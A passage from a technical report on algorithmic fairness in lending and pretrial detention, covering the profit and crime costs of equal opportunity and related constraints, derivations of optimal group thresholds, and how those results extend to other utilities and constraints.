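The exact figure is doubtful, though. Meursault and colleagues also report that, as a share of everyone in the poorer neighbourhoods, accepted people who repay rise from 58.6% to 68.2%, and accepted people who default rise from 2.3% to 4.1%. With a gain of 1 per repaid loan and a loss of 4 per default, the extra repayments add 9.6 per 100 people and the extra defaults subtract 7.2, so the lender's profit from these neighbourhoods should have gone up. The effect on profit was probably small.

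They also find that a better model can make up for the profit lost to the constraint. On a scale where 1,000 is the highest profit any of their rules achieved, the lender earns just under 995 with gradient-boosted decision trees and equal true positive rates. It earns just under 990 with logistic regression, a simpler and older technique, and a single cut-off. But a lender could use the better model with a single cut-off, so the constraint still costs it money.

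Cost estimates for equalized odds are much higher. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight ways of making credit models fairer, using seven data sets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. They split applicants at age 25 and measured unfairness as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between the two groups. Bringing this average below 0.2 cost 4.91% of the most profitable model's profit. Reducing it to zero cost more than 35%.

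A gap of 0.2 is wide, which makes the first figure less impressive than it sounds. The mortgage bank with true positive rates of 70% and 40% has an average gap of 0.19, so it would meet that limit without changing any decisions.

Kozodoi and colleagues also tried the 2016 method for equalized odds. It lost 59.73% of profit on average and widened the gap by 11%. Because the correction failed on new applicants, this loss is weak evidence of what meeting the criterion would cost. A rival method, which changes only the model's least certain decisions, narrowed the gap by about 75% and lost 31% of profit. Another, which penalises unfairness during training, lost 4% of profit but narrowed the gap by only 9%.

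These percentages are hard to compare with the FICO ones. In the European study, a default costs on average about 27 cents per euro lent, roughly what a repaid loan earns, whereas the FICO lender loses 4.6 times as much on a default as it would have gained from repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues also subtract from profit the interest forgone on rejected borrowers who would have repaid. This makes total profit smaller, so a given loss is a larger share of it.

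Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, compares equal opportunity with parity directly, using simulated applicants. Without any constraint, the lender loses $180,000. Equalizing true positive rates by race raises the loss to $365,000, and parity by race raises it to $450,000. For gender, the loss is $404,000 under equal opportunity and $398,000 under parity. The gender result is an example of parity costing less than equal opportunity, but the amounts themselves mean little because this lender loses money under every rule at the study's standard interest and default costs, and would do better to reject everybody.

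### The cost in pretrial detention

Outside lending, the public may bear the loss from requiring equal opportunity. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated this loss using data on 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, and compared rules that detain the riskiest 30% of defendants. Using a single risk cut-off for everyone prevents the most crime, but it detains 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detains 32% of those who are black and 14% of those who are white.

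They then imposed three fairness constraints, one at a time, and kept the share detained at 30%. So each low-risk person detained under a constrained rule takes the place of a riskier person, who is released.

| Constraint | Detainees who are low-risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (equal detention rates) | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality (equal false positive rates) | 14% | 7% |
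| Conditional statistical parity (equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions) | 10% | 4% |

Of every 1,000 defendants, 300 are detained, and statistical parity replaces about 51 of those 300 with lower-risk defendants. The percentages in the last column are relative to the violent crime that released defendants commit under the single cut-off.

The study did not test equal true positive rates, which under its labels would mean detaining the same share of future offenders in each group. The closest figure for equal opportunity is the 7% for predictive equality, because the two requirements are the same when release counts as the favourable decision.

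In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object that such estimates count arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the data exaggerate the risk that black defendants pose, and therefore the harm from releasing more of them. In one of their examples, black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

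The objection gives a reason to think that the true cost is below 7%, but it doesn't show how far below. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves note that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. Their clearest figures concern drugs, whereas the Broward estimate counts only arrests for violent crime, though they argue that the bias extends to violent crime.

They add that several models are often equally accurate but differ in how unequally they treat groups, so a court might find a fairer model without losing accuracy. That is plausible for an imperfect model like the one in Broward. If the score were exact, searching for another model wouldn't help, because none could beat the best group thresholds.

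Lending data can have the same problem with the recorded outcome. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study, by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou, of American mortgage applications from 2019. Narrowing the difference in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points raised approvals of black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, and those of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. The false positive rate rose by 362%. The model had learned from past approvals and denials, so a false positive here is an applicant whom a lender had once turned down. Nobody knows how many of these applicants would have defaulted, so the increase does not show how much the lender would lose.

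## What is the decision maker assumed to maximise?

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity with many pairs of thresholds, and the best pair depends on what the lender wants. Hardt and colleagues describe this aim as a loss to minimise, while Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe it as an "immediate utility" to maximise. A 2022 paper uses a more general utility with four values. For the same costs, all three lead to the same decisions and give a simple formula for the best thresholds.

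### Three ways to write the aim

Hardt and colleagues minimise the expected loss ℓ(d, y). When they search for thresholds, they set the loss from correct decisions to zero, leaving only the losses from the two kinds of error, ℓ(1, 0) and ℓ(0, 1).

Corbett-Davies and colleagues start from the choice that a court faces. Detaining a defendant may prevent a violent crime, but it also has a social and economic cost. Their Definition 3.1 gives the *immediate utility* of a decision rule as

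u(D, c) = E[YD] − c·E[D]

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. In their setting, where D=1 means detention, the first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes prevented, and E[D] to the number of people detained. The constant c is the cost of one detention, measured in prevented crimes. In lending, the first term counts repaid loans and the second charges a fixed cost for every loan.

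Since the decision maker knows only the success probability p and not Y, it helps to write the same utility as

u(D, c) = E[D(p − c)]

Each accepted person adds p − c to the decision maker's utility on average. Without a fairness constraint, the decision maker maximises utility by accepting everyone whose p is above c and nobody else.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this utility immediate because it leaves out long-term and systemic effects. It also treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly. They note that they could instead have defined it by the relative costs of false positives and false negatives, but they think their version is closer to the trade-off policymakers face.

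Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, give each cell of the confusion matrix its own value to the decision maker:

| | Y=1 | Y=0 |
|---|---|---|
| D=1 | u₁₁ | u₁₂ |
| D=0 | u₂₁ | u₂₂ |

The *decision-maker utility* is the average value of an outcome to the decision maker, taken over everyone it decides about. A bank can work out the value of each outcome from interest rates and its losses on defaults.

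Only two differences between the four values affect the decision. Let B = u₁₁ − u₂₁, the gain from accepting someone with Y=1 instead of rejecting them. Let C = u₂₂ − u₁₂, the loss from accepting someone with Y=0 instead of rejecting them. Accepting a person with success probability p changes expected utility by Bp − C(1 − p), which is positive when p is above C/(B + C).

This threshold depends on the values of correct decisions as well as errors. In one of their examples, Y=1 means that a defendant would reoffend and D=1 means detention. Every correct decision is worth 1, releasing a reoffender is worth −1, and detaining someone who would not reoffend is worth −10. A wrongful detention therefore yields 11 less than a correct release, so C is 11. Releasing a reoffender yields 2 less than detaining them, so B is 2. The threshold is 11/13, or about 0.85, whereas comparing only the errors would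 give 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two error values are swapped, the threshold drops to 2/13, or about 0.15.

### Why the three are equivalent

For any decision rule D, the decision-maker utility is

E[D(Bp − C(1 − p))] + K = (B + C)·E[D(p − c)] + K, where c = C/(B + C)

K is the utility of rejecting everybody, which doesn't depend on the rule. The decision-maker utility is therefore (B + C) times the immediate utility, plus a constant. If B + C is positive, a rule that maximises one also maximises the other. This holds under any fairness constraint, because the constraint removes the same rules from both problems.

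Expected loss is a utility with the sign reversed, so minimising it is the same as maximising the immediate utility with c = C/(B + C), where the gain B is ℓ(0, 1) − ℓ(1, 1) and the loss C is ℓ(1, 0) − ℓ(0, 0).

Only the ratio of C to B matters for the choice of rule, so a single number sums up each decision maker:

| Decision maker | B | C | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender in an example by Baumann and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 0.30 |
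| Anyone for whom all errors cost the same | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Lender in the Philadelphia Fed study | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Lender in the FICO case study | 18 | 82 | 0.82 |

If B and C are both positive, c lies between 0 and 1, as Definition 3.1 requires. If C were negative, the lender would profit even from people who default, so it would accept everybody. Equal opportunity would then hold without reducing the lender's profit.

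The constant c can also stand in for a quota. Suppose a lender has money for a fixed number of loans and wants as many of them as possible to be repaid. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that each quota corresponds to one value of c, and that the rule with the highest immediate utility at that value is also best for the quota. The result holds without fairness constraints and under each of the three they study. They could therefore fix the share of Broward County defendants detained at 30% without deciding how many prevented crimes a detention is worth.

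### Who introduced immediate utility?

The term *immediate utility* comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), but footnote 8 of Baumann and colleagues credits it to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). The footnote cites both papers by number and has the numbers swapped, so it also credits loss minimisation to Corbett-Davies and colleagues instead of Hardt, Price and Srebro. Baumann's doctoral dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the paper with the footnote uncorrected. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) has the correct attribution.

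The slip doesn't affect the 2022 paper's results, and the footnote is right that both earlier aims can be rewritten as decision-maker utility. But readers who follow the footnote will look for the term in the wrong paper, and they may miss that the 2017 definition was written for a court, with detention as D=1. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* describes immediate utility as measuring a rule's effect on society, and contrasts it with the utility of the person the decision is about. For example, a high-risk defendant benefits from release even if it does society great harm. In lending, the same formula measures a private firm's profit.

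### The best thresholds under equal opportunity

The formula E[D(p − c)] makes it fairly easy to derive the best rule for two groups. Let m₁ be the share of all applicants who belong to group 1 and have Y=1, and let m₀ be the same for group 0. Write E₁ and E₀ for each group's contribution to an average over all applicants. The true positive rate in group 1 is then E₁[Dp]/m₁, and the lender's problem is to maximise

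E₁[D(p − c)] + E₀[D(p − c)]

subject to

E₁[Dp]/m₁ = E₀[Dp]/m₀.

A *Lagrange multiplier* replaces the constraint with a price, λ, on the gap between the two rates. Subtracting λ times the gap from the utility and collecting terms gives

E₁[D(p(1 − λ/m₁) − c)] + E₀[D(p(1 + λ/m₀) − c)]

Nothing links the two groups any more, so the lender can decide on each person separately and accept everyone who adds a positive amount. Each group therefore has a lower-bound threshold:

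τ₁ = c/(1 − λ/m₁) and τ₀ = c/(1 + λ/m₀)

The remaining step is to find the λ at which the two true positive rates are equal. Suppose group 1 has the higher rate when both thresholds are c, as they are at λ = 0. As λ rises, τ₁ rises and τ₀ falls, which lowers the rate in group 1 and raises it in group 0. Before λ reaches m₁, τ₁ passes 1 and nobody in group 1 gets a loan. If the rates change continuously, they must be equal at some λ before that.

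With this penalty for the gap included, the two thresholds give the highest possible utility, and they leave no gap. Any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity also has no gap, so the penalty does not change its utility. No such rule can therefore do better than the two thresholds. The argument covers rules that use every feature of every applicant and rules that decide partly at random, provided p is the true success probability given those features and the group.

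The two threshold equations also show how far each threshold moves. They can be rearranged as m₁/τ₁ = (m₁ − λ)/c and m₀/τ₀ = (m₀ + λ)/c. When they are added, λ cancels out:

m₁/τ₁ + m₀/τ₀ = (m₁ + m₀)/c

So c is the harmonic mean of the two thresholds, weighted by the number of people with Y=1 in each group. With more than two groups, the sums run over all the groups.

The harmonic mean appears because the constraint concerns people who would repay, while the lender pays for everyone it accepts. At a threshold of 0.4, the lender must accept 2.5 more people on average to reach one more who repays. In general it must accept 1/τ people at a cost of c each, so one more repaid loan adds 1 − c/τ to the immediate utility. A small rise in the common true positive rate adds repaid loans in proportion to m₁ and m₀. At the best pair of thresholds, the gain in one group exactly offsets the loss in the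 other:

m₁(1 − c/τ₁) + m₀(1 − c/τ₀) = 0

This equivalent form of the formula implies that, unless both thresholds equal c, one is above c and the other is below it, so the lender becomes stricter with one group and more lenient with the other.

### An example with two groups

The following numbers are calculated for this report, not taken from the papers. The two groups are equally large and c is 0.5, so a default loses as much as a repaid loan earns. In group 1, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In group 0, p has density 2(1 − p), so low values are more common. The base rates are 1/2 in group 1 and 1/3 in group 0, so their weights in the harmonic mean are 0.6 and 0.4.

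Integrating over everyone above the threshold gives the true positive rates:

TPR₁ = 1 − τ₁²

TPR₀ = 1 − 3τ₀² + 2τ₀³

With the single cut-off of 0.5, the true positive rates are 0.75 and 0.50. Equal opportunity requires τ₁² = 3τ₀² − 2τ₀³, and the harmonic-mean formula requires 0.6/τ₁ + 0.4/τ₀ = 2. The only solution with both thresholds between 0 and 1 has τ₁ at about 0.596 and τ₀ at about 0.402, which gives both groups a true positive rate of about 0.644.

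For 10,000 applicants in each group, the results are:

| Rule and group | Threshold | TPR | Loans | Repaid | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off, group 1 | 0.500 | 75.0% | 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| Single cut-off, group 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% | 2,500 | 1,667 | 833 |
| Equal opportunity, group 1 | 0.596 | 64.4% | 4,037 | 3,222 | 815 |
| Equal opportunity, group 0 | 0.402 | 64.4% | 3,570 | 2,148 | 1,422 |

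If a repaid loan earns $1 and a default loses $1, profit falls from about $3,330 to about $3,130, so the lender keeps 94% of its immediate utility. In group 0, 481 more people get loans and repay them, but 528 people in group 1 who would have repaid no longer get loans, so the total number of creditworthy people with a loan falls by 47.

The multiplier makes the lender behave as if a repaid loan earned 68 cents in group 1 and $1.48 in group 0, while a default still lost $1 in both. If a regulator taxed repaid loans in group 1 and subsidised those in group 0 to produce these earnings, a profit-maximising lender would choose the same thresholds without any fairness rule.

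The lender loses much less immediate utility by moving both thresholds than by moving one. If it keeps group 1's threshold at 0.5 and lowers only group 0's, it has to lower that threshold to about 0.326, and it keeps 89% of its immediate utility. If it leaves group 0's threshold unchanged and raises group 1's to about 0.707, it keeps 87%.

The best thresholds also depend on group sizes. If group 0 makes up a tenth of applicants, they are about 0.518 for group 1 and 0.340 for group 0, and both groups have a true positive rate of 73%. The larger group's threshold barely changes, and the lender keeps 98.5% of its immediate utility.

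Percentages like these depend on what counts as zero utility, even though the best thresholds don't. If the decision maker in the example with two equally large groups values each correct decision at 1 and each error at 0, c is still 0.5 and the thresholds are the same, but the utility is now accuracy, which falls from 75% to 74%. That is a loss of just over 1% of its original value, compared with 6% of immediate utility for the same change in decisions. The difference comes from the constant K, because accuracy also counts correct rejections. Comparing the utility lost to fairness across studies therefore requires knowing what value each study assigns to a rejection.

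### Who proved that thresholds are best?

The 2016 paper does not contain this derivation. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the best thresholds, and their Proposition 5.2 establishes that a lender with an exact score needs only the score and the group. In the FICO case study they say they "can show" that every profit-maximising classifier uses thresholds, but they don't give the proof. Corbett-Davies and colleagues write in a footnote that the earlier paper "hint[s] at the optimality" of its algorithm, which is indeed optimal, without proving it.

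The comment is right about the last step, but Proposition 5.2 already establishes much of the result. It leaves open only whether the best rule based on score and group is a threshold, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma settles that for equal opportunity.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a full proof in their Theorem 3.2, but for predictive equality. Swapping the labels of both the outcome and the decision turns predictive equality into equal opportunity and changes the cost c to 1 − c. For example, detaining people whose risk is above 0.3 is the same as releasing people whose chance of good conduct is above 0.7.

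The proof shows that any rule that doesn't use thresholds can be improved by exchanging accepted people for rejected people in the same group. Suppose a bank accepts ten applicants with a 40% chance of repaying and rejects five from the same group with an 80% chance. On average, four people in each set would repay, so accepting the five instead of the ten leaves the true positive rate unchanged but reduces the expected number of defaults from six to one. The bank can keep making such exchanges until nobody it accepts has a lower chance of repaying than anybody it rejects in the same group, at which point it is using a threshold.

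The theorem assumes that p has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, which ensures that thresholds with exactly equal rates exist and that only one rule is best. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that thresholds are still best if the law allows a small fixed gap between the groups' rates, because each exchange leaves the rates unchanged.

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove the result for equal opportunity directly, with repayment as the good outcome. Their bank earns a fixed profit B on each repaid loan and takes a fixed loss C on each default. They also allow other utilities, provided that both the expected utility of a loan and its ratio to the chance of repayment, p, rise with the score. With a fixed profit and loss, this ratio is B + C − C/p, which rises with p when a default loses money.

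Liu and colleagues work with scores that take a limited number of values, as credit scores do, so the bank may have to choose at random among people exactly at the threshold. Their Theorem 6.2 gives the condition that the best acceptance rates must meet. The harmonic mean formula follows from this condition once the gain and loss are fixed, though they don't write it in that form.

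## Does the solution hold for other decision-maker utilities?

Separate thresholds on the success probability p are the best way to meet equal opportunity when each acceptance is worth p − c. Many decision makers have other payoffs. A lender earns more from a large loan than a small one, a college has limited places, and an employer may want recruits from several backgrounds.

Hardt and colleagues show that a lender with an exact score needs only that score and the applicant's group. Their proof replaces an applicant's features with those of a random person from the same group with the same score, which leaves the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group unchanged. Score and group are therefore enough for any utility that can be calculated from that distribution. If the utility depends on anything else about the applicant, the replacement can change it and the proof fails.

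The utility needn't be an average over people. For example, a bank might pay a penalty if more than 5% of its loans default, and the default rate can be calculated from the joint distribution. For thresholds to be best, the decision maker must also prefer to accept fewer people with Y=0 at any given true positive rate.

Mitchell and colleagues list three assumptions behind the usual ways of evaluating decisions:

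- *Separately*: the value of the whole is the sum of the values of individual decisions, and a decision about one person doesn't affect another person's outcome.
- *Symmetrically*: the same combination of decision and outcome has the same value for everyone.
- *Simultaneously*: the decision maker evaluates all the decisions as one batch, so their order and timing don't matter.

They note that a single cut-off for everybody is guaranteed to maximise utility only if all three conditions hold and the score is accurate. Group thresholds under equal opportunity are somewhat more robust and still work under some violations of each condition.

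### Payoffs that differ between groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, raise the hypothetical case that detaining a black defendant harms society more than detaining a white one. The 2016 solution still holds even though the loss then differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues write the loss as a function of decision and outcome only, but their replacement also keeps the group fixed, so the loss may depend on the group too.

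Let each group have its own values of B (the gain from accepting someone with Y=1) and C (the loss from accepting someone with Y=0). Equal opportunity adds a bonus μ for each accepted person with Y=1. The bonus is positive in the group whose true positive rate has to rise and negative in the other. In the earlier notation, μ₁ = −λ/m₁ and μ₀ = λ/m₀. The decision maker accepts a person if

Bp − C(1 − p) + μp > 0, which means p > C/(B + C + μ).

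B, C and μ are constants within a group, so each group still has one threshold.

In the earlier example of two equally large groups with c = 0.5, the best thresholds were 0.596 for group 1 and 0.402 for group 0 when all loans were the same size. If loans in group 1 are four times as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.537 and 0.355. Turning away good borrowers in group 1 now costs the lender more, so it closes the gap mainly by lending more in group 0.

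The formula assumes that C is positive. If a lender profits from defaults in one group, say through late fees, the rule may be reversed for that group. When the lender has to lower that group's true positive rate, the most profitable way can be to reject the people most likely to repay.

### Payoffs that differ within a group

Payoffs can also differ between members of the same group. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that a policymaker might set a different threshold for single parents, because detaining them does more social harm. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of that paper, discuss screening for diabetes. If early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should screen everyone with a risk of at least 2%. If it were worth only 20 times the cost for older patients, their threshold would be 5%. Without a fairness constraint, the decision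 maker can handle such cases by accepting everyone whose own expected payoff is positive.

With equal opportunity, let v(x) be the expected value of accepting a person with features x instead of rejecting them. The decision maker wants the highest average of D·v(x) at equal true positive rates. The same Lagrange multiplier as before separates the groups, and the best rule accepts a person if

v(x) + μp(x) > 0

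with one μ for each group. People with the same p can now get different decisions, so a threshold on p alone is no longer enough.

Suppose a loan of size L is worth L(p − c), with c = 0.8, so a repaid loan of size 1 earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8. The lender accepts everyone whose p is above cL/(L + μ). Let μ be 0.25 in the group whose rate has to rise. If the other group has 2.5 times as many people who would repay, its μ is −0.1.

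| Loan size | Threshold without constraint | Threshold if μ = 0.25 | Threshold if μ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The thresholds for small loans move much further than those for large ones. The true positive rate weights every borrower equally regardless of loan size, so a small loan to someone who repays raises it as much as a large one, at a quarter of the risk. The lender therefore meets the constraint mostly by granting small loans in one group and refusing them in the other. An auditor who sees only decisions, outcomes and groups would miss this because the test ignores loan size.

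A rule that uses only the score and the group can't do the same. Take 100 applicants with p = 0.7 from the group with μ = 0.25, half of whom want a loan of size 1 and half a loan of size 4. The best rule accepts the 50 small applications and rejects the large ones. On average, 35 people repay and the lender loses 50 × 0.1 = 5. A rule that doesn't use loan size has to give all 100 applicants the same chance. If it accepts each with probability 1/2, it also makes 50 loans on average, of which 35 are repaid, but half of the loans are large, so the average loss is 25 × 0.1 + 25 × 0.4 = 12.5. The two rules produce different profits even though the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group is the same.

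The best rule limited to score and group may not be a threshold, because it has to use the average loan size at each score. In the group with μ = −0.1, suppose that applicants with p = 0.9 want loans of size 4, and those with p = 0.98 want loans of size 0.5. Accepting an applicant with p = 0.9 adds 0.4 − 0.09 = 0.31, while accepting one with p = 0.98 adds 0.09 − 0.098 = −0.008. The lender would reject its safest applicants because the gain from their small loans doesn't offset their effect on the true positive rate.

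The repair is to let the rule see v as well as p and the group. The replacement argument then works again, with features drawn from people who match on all three. No other information about the applicant can improve the rule. Each group even keeps a single cut-off, although on a different scale. Dividing the condition by p gives

v(x)/p(x) > −μ

so the lender can rank each group by expected profit per expected repayer and accept from the top. If all loans have the same size, this ranking is the same as ranking by p, and the original thresholds return.

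Corbett-Davies and colleagues write that they could let the harm of a crime and the cost of a detention vary between people without much effect on their formal results. Each group would still have its own cut-off, but their theorem as stated puts that cut-off on p, which is no longer right when costs vary. They keep the costs uniform because the individual costs and benefits of detention are hard to estimate. A bank has less reason to assume uniform costs, since it knows how much each applicant wants to borrow.

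### A fixed number of places

When acceptances are capped, an optimal decision rule still needs only the score and group. A cap does seem to breach the assumption that decisions are separate, since one person's acceptance can mean another's rejection. But the acceptance rate can be calculated from the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group, so "equal true positive rates and at most 25% accepted" is an oblivious property, and Proposition 5.2 of the 2016 paper covers every such property.

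Proposition 3.3 of Corbett-Davies and colleagues matches each quota to one value of c. It is stated for predictive equality, not for equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). Swapping the labels of both outcomes and decisions turns predictive equality into equal opportunity, and a fixed number of detentions into a fixed number of releases, so the result carries over.

Return to the two groups with 10,000 applicants each and loans of equal size, and suppose that the lender has money for 5,000 loans.

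| | Single cut-off | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, group 1 | 0.634 | 0.729 |
| Threshold, group 0 | 0.634 | 0.521 |
| Loans, group 1 | 3,660 | 2,708 |
| Loans, group 0 | 1,340 | 2,292 |
| TPR, group 1 | 59.8% | 46.8% |
| TPR, group 0 | 30.4% | 46.8% |
| Loans repaid | 4,003 | 3,902 |

Equal opportunity reduces the number of repaid loans by 2.5%. If the lender uses thresholds, the two conditions (equal rates and 5,000 loans) determine both of them. Every lender with a c below about 0.63 would lend all the money and therefore use the same thresholds.

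When loans differ in size, the effect of a shortage depends on whether the lender is short of money or of staff to process applications. A shortage of money has the same effect as a higher c, because each loan uses up the budget in proportion to its size. If staff are short, each loan uses one place whatever its size, and the lender accepts people with v + μp > κ, where κ is the price of a place. This raises the threshold more for small loans than for large ones. With κ = 0.1, the thresholds in the group with μ = 0.25 rise from 0.64 to 0.72 for small loans and from 0.75 to 0.78 for large ones.

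A cap on places causes problems when applicants arrive one at a time, because the solution assumes that decisions are simultaneous. Fixed thresholds fill the right number of places only on average. A college that has filled nine-tenths of its places halfway through the season should raise its cut-offs, so later applicants face a stricter standard than earlier ones. If one group tends to apply late, the groups' true positive rates over the whole season will differ, even though they were equal at each moment.

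### When one decision changes the value of another

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a family in which denying one member a loan makes it harder for another to repay. Suppose 100 couples apply, and everyone has the same score and belongs to the same group. A borrower has an 80% chance of repaying if their partner also gets a loan and a 60% chance if not. The bank can make 100 loans. On average, 80 are repaid if it lends to both members of 50 couples, and 60 if it lends to one member of every couple. A rule that uses only score and group can at best accept each person with a probability of one half, in which case 70 loans are repaid on average.

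Equal opportunity becomes unclear because whether a person would repay now depends on what the bank decides about their partner. The bank has to specify which decision about the partner it is assuming before it can compare approval rates among people who would repay. It could avoid the problem by treating each couple as one applicant, but that only works if it knows who is connected to whom and the connections are few.

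Some side effects don't cause this problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that a foreclosure can lower the value of neighbouring properties. If each foreclosure does the same damage, it adds a constant to C, and group thresholds remain best for a decision maker that counts it. But if the tenth foreclosure on a street does more harm than the first, the value of one loan depends on the others nearby, and the joint distribution of decision, outcome and group doesn't include location.

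Corbett-Davies and Goel also name risk aversion as a reason to depart from simple thresholds. A lender that dislikes risk on each loan separately only needs different values for the four combinations of decision and outcome, which the solution allows. But if a lender worries about its total profit, the value of one loan can depend on the others. For example, if many borrowers work for the same employer, they may default together, so each loan to one of them makes the next one riskier. A lender with many loans faces little of this risk if defaults are independent.

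### Decision makers who value a diverse intake

A college may want students who will graduate and also want more students from an underrepresented group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) defines the value of admitting an applicant as the chance of graduating plus a fixed bonus β (λ in the paper) for members of that group. The bonus breaks symmetry because it makes the payoff differ between groups, but the solution still takes the form of group thresholds, provided the bonus is smaller than the cost of an admission.

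A fixed bonus is a crude model of diversity, since the hundredth student from a group may add less than the first. If the bonus shrinks as the group's share grows, the decisions depend on each other. But the share is still part of the joint distribution, so score and group are enough, and the best thresholds are those for a fixed bonus equal to the value of one more student at the final share. The solution fails if the college wants a mix of other traits, such as instruments played or home regions, because a rule that uses only score and group can't distinguish students by those traits.

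Such preferences have little effect under equal opportunity. In the example with two groups, no cap and c = 0.5, a bonus of 0.1 for group 0 raises its share of acceptances from 33% to 42% without a fairness constraint, but only from 46.9% to 47.3% under equal opportunity. The decision maker can't accept a larger share of the qualified people in group 0 without doing the same in group 1, so it lowers both thresholds, to about 0.359 and 0.542. If the number of places is fixed, the bonus doesn't change the thresholds.

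Nilforoshan and colleagues ask whether fairness constraints serve people with such preferences. They consider a family of decision makers who all value graduation and share a cap on admissions, but give different weights β ≥ 0 to diversity. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if every member of the family prefers some other policy within the cap. They show (Proposition 1) that any policy that isn't dominated, even in a weaker sense, uses a threshold for each group. As in the earlier exchange argument, admitting a stronger applicant in place of a weaker one from the same group raises expected graduations without changing diversity.

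Their Theorem 1 concerns three constraints:

- *Counterfactual equalized odds* is equalized odds with Y defined as what would happen after acceptance, here whether the applicant would graduate. Y has worked this way for loans throughout.
- *Conditional principal fairness* requires equal admission rates among applicants who would have the same results if admitted and the same results if rejected, and who share certain chosen features.
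- *Path-specific fairness* requires that changing an applicant's race, and letting the change act only through chosen causal routes such as schooling, would not alter the chance of admission.

For almost every distribution of applicants, every policy that meets one of these constraints is strongly Pareto dominated. "Almost every" is used in the technical sense that exceptions are so rare that a slight change to the distribution will typically remove them. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each constraint produced fewer graduates and less diversity than some alternative policy. The version of path-specific fairness in that simulation required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

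The proof for equalized odds starts from the fact that an undominated policy must use thresholds. The cap and the equal rates among future graduates determine those thresholds, so the rates among non-graduates would be equal only by coincidence. Moving a few non-graduates across a threshold makes those rates unequal. An appendix extends the result to ordinary equalized odds.

The proof doesn't cover equal opportunity on its own, because it relies on a second condition that equal opportunity doesn't impose. The lender with 5,000 loans shows that an equal opportunity rule can avoid being dominated. Its thresholds of 0.729 and 0.521 give false positive rates of 7.3% and 11.0%, so the rule fails equalized odds. But a decision maker with no fairness constraint and a diversity bonus of 0.208, the difference between the thresholds, would choose the same rule. No alternative can therefore be better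 for every decision maker in the family. This result depends on the favoured group having the lower true positive rate under a single cut-off. If it had the higher rate, equal opportunity would reduce both graduations and diversity, and the single cut-off would dominate it.

A fourth constraint, *counterfactual predictive parity*, requires that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. It also has only one condition for a yes-or-no outcome, so a policy that meets it can sometimes be undominated. Proposition 2 shows that this can't happen if graduation chances follow beta distributions (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) of a certain kind and the underrepresented group has the lower average. Under a single cut-off, that group's rejected applicants would be less likely to graduate than the other group's. To equalize the shares, the college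 has to reject stronger applicants from the group it wants to admit more of.

These theorems apply only to decision makers who judge policies by graduation and diversity alone. They give no reason to reject the view that qualified applicants are owed equal chances, even if this somewhat reduces both. Nilforoshan and colleagues also assume that one student's admission doesn't affect another's graduation. They set aside the possibility that a diverse class helps everyone in it graduate, although Corbett-Davies and Goel cite that kind of benefit as a reason admissions decisions can't be judged one at a time.

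## Does the solution hold for other fairness constraints?

A regulator may ask for something other than equal true positive rates. If each acceptance is still worth p − c, the best rule is still a lower-bound threshold for each group under several of these constraints. But some constraints may lead a profit-maximising lender to turn away the safest applicants in one group, or force it to reject good applicants at random.

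### Constraints that keep ordinary thresholds

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that lower-bound thresholds are optimal under demographic parity, conditional statistical parity and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). Conditional statistical parity compares only people who share a "legitimate" characteristic, such as the number of prior convictions, and requires a separate threshold for each combination of group and characteristic.

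The proof uses the same kind of exchange within a group as the argument for equal opportunity. Under the two parity constraints, the exchange is one for one. If a bank accepts someone with p = 0.8 instead of someone with p = 0.4, the acceptance rate stays the same and the bank expects 0.4 more repaid loans.

Equal false positive rates require an extra step, because swapping applicants one for one changes the rate. Suppose the bank accepts ten applicants with repayment probability p = 0.4, of whom six would default on average, and rejects 30 from the same group with p = 0.8, of whom six would also default on average. If it accepts the 30 instead of the ten, the false positive rate stays the same, but the expected number of repaid loans rises from four to 24. In general, replacing weak applicants with an equal number of strong ones lowers the expected number of defaulters accepted. The bank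 can then accept more people until the false positive rate returns to its old level. Expected defaults are then the same as before the swap, so the net increase in borrowers equals the increase in expected repaid loans.

The price on the gap between groups, used earlier for equal opportunity, gives the same result and shows why it holds. With μ again as the group's bonus or penalty, the bank accepts a person under these conditions:

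| Constraint | Accept if |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | p − c + μ > 0 |
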